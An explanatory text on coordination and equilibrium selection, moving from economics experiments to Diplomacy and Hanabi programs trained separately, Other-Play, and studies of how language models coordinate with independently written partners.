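Some other promising results have held up less well. Siegfried Berninghaus and Karl-Martin Ehrhart (1998) had groups of eight play either 10 or 90 rounds, with lower stakes per round in the longer version. Only one of six groups reached the best equilibrium in 10 rounds, but five of six did in 90. Later experiments suggest that more time doesn't solve the problem by itself. Roy Chen and Yan Chen (2011) reported that giving people a shared group identity raised their efforts. When Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 economics experiments in 2016, that result was one of the seven that failed to replicate.

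### When there is only one round

People with no earlier rounds to learn from may be far from an equilibrium, as the first-round choices in the 1990 experiment show. If 15 people chose independently with those frequencies, the chance that they all chose the same effort would be less than one in ten million.

People may still draw on experience with similar games, but this helps only if their experiences agree. Suppose one person learned to play in a group that settled on 7 and another in a group that settled on 1. Each learned an equilibrium strategy that worked well with their own group. If they play a single round together using those strategies, the first earns 0.10 and the second earns 0.70.

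## Diplomacy and Hanabi: programs trained separately

Computer programs make it easy to study what happens when players who learned in different groups meet. Researchers can train two programs separately, let each settle on its own way of playing, and then have them play together.

### Learning by self-play

Many game programs learn by *self-play*, in which they play against copies of themselves and gradually shift towards the actions that have worked best. This gives them unlimited practice without human examples. But a program that does well against its copies may do badly against players who behave differently, as MacQueen and Wright (2023) explain in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*. Two runs of the same method can produce different strategies even if only the random numbers in training differ.

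In a two-player zero-sum game, pairing separately trained programs should do little harm, because any two equilibrium strategies fit together and even an approximate equilibrium strategy guarantees almost the value of the game. So if a program does much worse than the value against a program from another run, its strategy can't have been close to an equilibrium.

In other games, separate training runs may reach equilibria that don't fit together. In a matching game, for example, each run may settle on a different action. With three or more players, a run may not reach a Nash equilibrium. Common methods then guarantee only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices can be correlated through their shared training history. A program that joins new players keeps its strategy, but without that shared history its choices are no longer correlated with the other players' choices.

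A program can also be vulnerable when the equilibria are exchangeable. In one of MacQueen and Wright's examples, Ann can relax or defend, while Ben and Cara can each attack Ann or each other. An attack wins a chip from the victim unless Ann is defending or the victim attacks back. In every equilibrium Ben and Cara attack each other, so Ann can do anything, and the equilibria are exchangeable. But if Ann has learned to relax and they both attack her instead, she loses two chips.

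MacQueen and Wright's experiments suggest that self-play in Leduc poker, a small version of the game, leads to strategies that largely avoid this problem. The game then behaves almost like a collection of two-player zero-sum games, each close to equilibrium by itself. Something similar may explain why Pluribus did so well against professionals.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They write down orders for all their units and reveal them at the same time, and a player who controls 18 centres wins. Units can support each other's moves, but a support order works only if it exactly matches the move. In the experiments described here, players couldn't send messages, so they could coordinate only through their orders. The winner scores 1, and in a draw the surviving players divide 1 among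 themselves. Since the scores always add up to 1, subtracting 1/7 from each player's score makes the game zero-sum.

In Diplomacy, a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes DORA, a program that learned to choose among them without training on human games. In each position, one neural network proposes promising combinations and another estimates the value of the positions they lead to. DORA calculates an approximate equilibrium among these combinations, looks for better ones it may have missed, and trains both networks on the results.

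The researchers first trained DORA on a popular two-player version, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules as the full game. Five leading players of this version, including the top-ranked one, played 26 games against it. DORA's average score was 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck, so it was clearly stronger than the best humans.

They then trained DORA on the seven-player game and compared it with three programs that had learned from human games. DipNet imitates human players, and SearchBot improves on human-like play by calculating an approximate equilibrium each turn. The third, labeled "human-started" in the table, began by imitating humans and then continued with self-play much like DORA's. The table gives the average score of one program playing against six copies of another. If all the programs played equally well, the lone program would score 1/7, about 14.3%.

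| One program | Among six DipNets | Among six SearchBots | Among six DORAs | Among six human-started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DipNet | – | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

Bakhtin and colleagues also trained DORA a second time. One program from the first run scored 7.5% against six from the second, and one from the second scored 3.2% against six from the first.

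### Incompatible equilibria or weak play?

Bakhtin and colleagues infer that Diplomacy has several equilibria that don't fit together, and that separate runs of DORA may reach different ones. For example, two allies can attack with either of two units, as long as the other unit supports the attack. Each choice may be stable, but a player who makes one among players used to the other will send support to the wrong place.

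The scores suggest a mismatch, because DORA and SearchBot each score below 1/7 when outnumbered by the other. If DORA were simply stronger, it should score above 1/7 among six SearchBots, as the human-started program does. The two runs of DORA also did badly with each other, although they used the same method.

If both runs had reached equilibria and these were exchangeable, replacing one program from the first run with one from the second would give another equilibrium. The old and new strategies would both be best replies to the other six, so they would earn the same score, which averages 1/7 (about 14.3%) over the seven countries. The scores of 7.5% and 3.2% are well below this, so either the equilibria are not exchangeable or at least one run had not reached an equilibrium.

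The second possibility is worth taking seriously because, with seven players, DORA's method isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and it considers only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. Weak play also caused some of its trouble with unfamiliar opponents. A similar program trained without the search for missed orders scored only 3.5% among six SearchBots, but a short period of further training with that search raised its score to 8.0%.

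No program in the table scored above 1/7 among six DORAs. This is only weak evidence that DORA had reached an equilibrium, because none of the programs had trained specifically to exploit it. In the two-player game, DORA beat top humans, but a program trained to exploit it won about 90% of the time. The seven-player experiments therefore show that separately trained programs can fail to fit together, but not that each had found an equilibrium.

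### Anchoring the program to human play

A program that will play with people needs to learn strategies that fit theirs. Starting from human play is not enough, because self-play gradually leads the program away from human strategies. In Diplomacy, a program that started from human play scored 36% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates, but only 28% after 300,000.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept their program Diplodocus close to human play throughout training. They first trained a network to imitate human players. During self-play, each player then maximised

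expected payoff − λ × distance from the imitated human play.

The distance is zero if the player chooses every action exactly as often as the imitation does. The number λ sets the strength of the anchor. If it is very large, the player simply imitates humans, and if it is close to zero, the player cares only about the payoff. With the measure of distance they used, the best strategy chooses an action with a probability proportional to

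human probability × exp(expected payoff / λ).

A small matching game shows how this can select an equilibrium. Two players each get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, and humans choose the first action 80% of the time. With λ = 1, the only stable outcome is for both players to choose the first action about 90% of the time. With λ = 0.1, there is also a stable outcome in which both almost always choose the second. A weak anchor may therefore leave several equilibria, though players who start from human habits will still move towards the first action.

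Diplodocus allows for differences in how closely players follow human habits. It models the other players with different values of λ and uses a low value for itself, so it can prepare for human-like opponents and still play strongly.

In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, each game had six humans and one program, and the humans didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%. A program that had learned the best replies to imitated human play averaged 23%, and DORA averaged 13%, slightly below an equal share of 1/7. Among the 43 players with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error are too large to show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, but it fit in with human players much better than DORA did.

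More recent Diplomacy programs use language models. In *DipLLM* (2025), Xu, Chai and colleagues trained one towards a similar equilibrium anchored to human play. The resulting model beat Cicero, an earlier program from Meta, in games without messages, using 1.5% as much training data. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) showed that general-purpose language models can play the full game, including negotiation, without special training. In its main test, each model played France against the same set of opponents, which measures strength rather than whether separately learned strategies fit together.

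### Hanabi and the problem of private codes

In Hanabi, all the players share one score, so conflicting interests can't explain a bad result. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. The players try to play the cards of each colour in order, and they use a limited supply of hints to point out the cards of one colour or number in a partner's hand. A perfect game scores 25. Good players also agree on conventions that give hints meaning beyond the literal.

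Programs that learn by self-play invent such conventions too, but they can be arbitrary. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that hinted at a particular colour to tell its partner to discard their first card. A partner from another training run took the same hint as an instruction to play their second card. Zero-shot coordination means playing well with a new partner without practising together.

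The researchers trained 12 programs with each of four methods. The first was ordinary self-play, and the second also trained programs to predict whether a card was playable. The other two added a new method, Other-Play, to each of these.

| Training method | With own training partner | With separately trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
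| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with prediction task and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Programs from all four methods scored about equally well with their own training partners. Those trained by ordinary self-play had learned private codes, which was apparent only from their scores with separately trained partners.

### How Other-Play works

Other-Play makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. Before each game, it renames the colours at random, separately for each player, so one player's "blue" may be the other's "red". The rules treat all colours alike, so this doesn't change the game. But a program can no longer learn that a blue hint means "play your second card", because its partner may see a hint about a different colour.

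More generally, let J(π₁, π₂) be the players' expected score with strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair with the highest score. Other-Play maximises the average of

J(π₁, φ(π₂))

over all the ways φ of renaming things that leave the game unchanged.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the idea with two players who each choose one of ten levers. If both choose the same lever, they get a reward of 1 for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. Programs trained by self-play settle on one of the nine and earn 1 in training. But a partner from another run will probably have settled on a different lever, and two players who choose among the nine at random earn 1/9 on average. Other-Play can swap the names of the nine levers with each other but not with the tenth, because its reward is different. Two players who both choose the tenth therefore always earn 0.9, and programs from separate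 runs all learn to choose it.

Other-Play only works if the game has an option that stands out without labels. In Nash's third example, renaming makes the players match half the time whatever they choose, so Other-Play gives no reason to prefer one strategy over another.

Some private codes also survive in Hanabi. One program used a hint about any colour to mean "play the fifth card", and renaming the colours does not change that convention. The designers must also tell the program which renamings leave the game unchanged.

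Hu and colleagues proved that if labels carry no information and one designer uses Other-Play, another designer can do no better than to use it too. But like the theories of equilibrium selection, this result assumes that everyone follows the same rule. In a first test with partners who don't follow it, 20 members of a board game club played Hanabi with an Other-Play program and with a strong self-play program. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play program and 9.15 with the self-play program.

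### Recent results with trained programs

Researchers usually test coordination by pairing programs from separate runs of the same code, which *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) describes as an easy proxy for playing with completely different partners. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026), Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues tested whether differences in the code matter. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play for the cooperative card game Yokai and kept the 11 whose programs played well with their own training partners. Separately trained partners scored 4.89 on average if they came from the same version and 4.85 if they came from different versions. The usual test therefore seems adequate for different versions of one method, though the study covered only Other-Play and Yokai.

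With the best methods, Hanabi programs from separate training runs now play together almost as well as programs from the same run. Some of these methods reward programs for acting more randomly during training, which discourages arbitrary codes without requiring a list of renamings. In *off-belief learning*, programs interpret a partner's past actions as if the partner had followed a fixed rule, such as choosing at random, so a hint means little more than it literally reveals.

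*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with programs written by language models. It also tests how well each program plays with outside partners: bots that learned from human games and a bot that follows conventions popular among human players.

| Method | Own training partner | Separate run | Bots that learned from humans | Bot with human conventions |
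|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with more randomness | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Written by Claude Fable 5.1, given the conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Self-play guided by a program that GPT-6 Astra wrote | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

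Adding randomness lets programs from separate runs coordinate almost perfectly with each other, but they still do badly with partners who follow human conventions. Coordinating with a program from another run of the same method is therefore much easier than coordinating with a partner who learned differently.

### Language models as partners

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that language models often fail to coordinate, even though they have read much of the same text and so might share ideas about what is natural. In one of their games, Alice sees a cat or a dog and can switch a lamp on or off to tell Bob which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 and a wrong one loses them 10. Alice can also give up 5 to remove a wall and let Bob see the animal.

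"On means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions. If Alice and Bob each choose one at random, their expected payoff is 0, so removing the wall for a certain 5 is better. But Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, used the lamp to mean a cat, and GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the same signal to mean a dog. Each treated its own convention as the natural one. Some models wrote programs that relied on alphabetical order, which is no safer because "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

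Labels can also conflict with payoffs. In another game, one lever paid slightly more than the others, while a different lever had a big red arrow pointing at it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the better-paying lever, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the one with the arrow in all six runs. Either rule would have worked if both models had followed it.

Hayler and colleagues then gave the models a shared instruction to avoid any convention that could be replaced by an equally good one. In the lamp game, this instruction led them to remove the wall consistently. It also reduced failures in several other games, but it made the models too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention during play.

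Most of these tests used older models, and newer ones can do much better when they have time to develop a strategy. Chirra and colleagues asked models to write complete game-playing programs that would work with independently written partners. Each run lasted up to two hours, started without access to the other runs, and used differently worded instructions. The model could test its drafts only in self-play.

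In Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game, some kitchens require players to form a convention during the game. In one of these, self-play programs scored 194 with their own training partners but −30 with partners from another run. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 231 and 218 respectively. Programs written by different companies' models also worked together better than programs from separate runs of any earlier method. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), mixed Hanabi teams of Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini scored between what each model scored with its own copies.

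Familiarity with the games may have helped, but it probably doesn't explain everything. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six standard kitchens, yet its programs coordinated better than those from all the earlier methods, and the models also did well in two new kitchens. A common background is also not enough to produce a good fit. When Chirra and colleagues told the models to maximise their self-play score instead, the stronger models' programs scored higher with their own partners, but the gap between those scores and their scores with programs from other runs grew. In the lamp game, Hayler and colleagues found that newer models don't reliably choose the safe option. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

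Written conventions help when the partner is known to follow them. In Hanabi, Claude Fable 5.1's programs scored 14.87 with the bot that follows human conventions, and 20.25 when the model was given a description of those conventions. Programs written by language models still play Hanabi less skilfully than the best programs produced by training, so Chirra and colleagues combined the two methods. They trained a network by self-play with a penalty for departing from the written program's moves, much as Diplodocus was anchored to human play. The network was almost as good as the best earlier methods across separate runs, and better than all of them with the outside bots. These bots are stand-ins for people, and Chirra and colleagues caution that success with them is not evidence of safe or effective coordination with humans in the real world.
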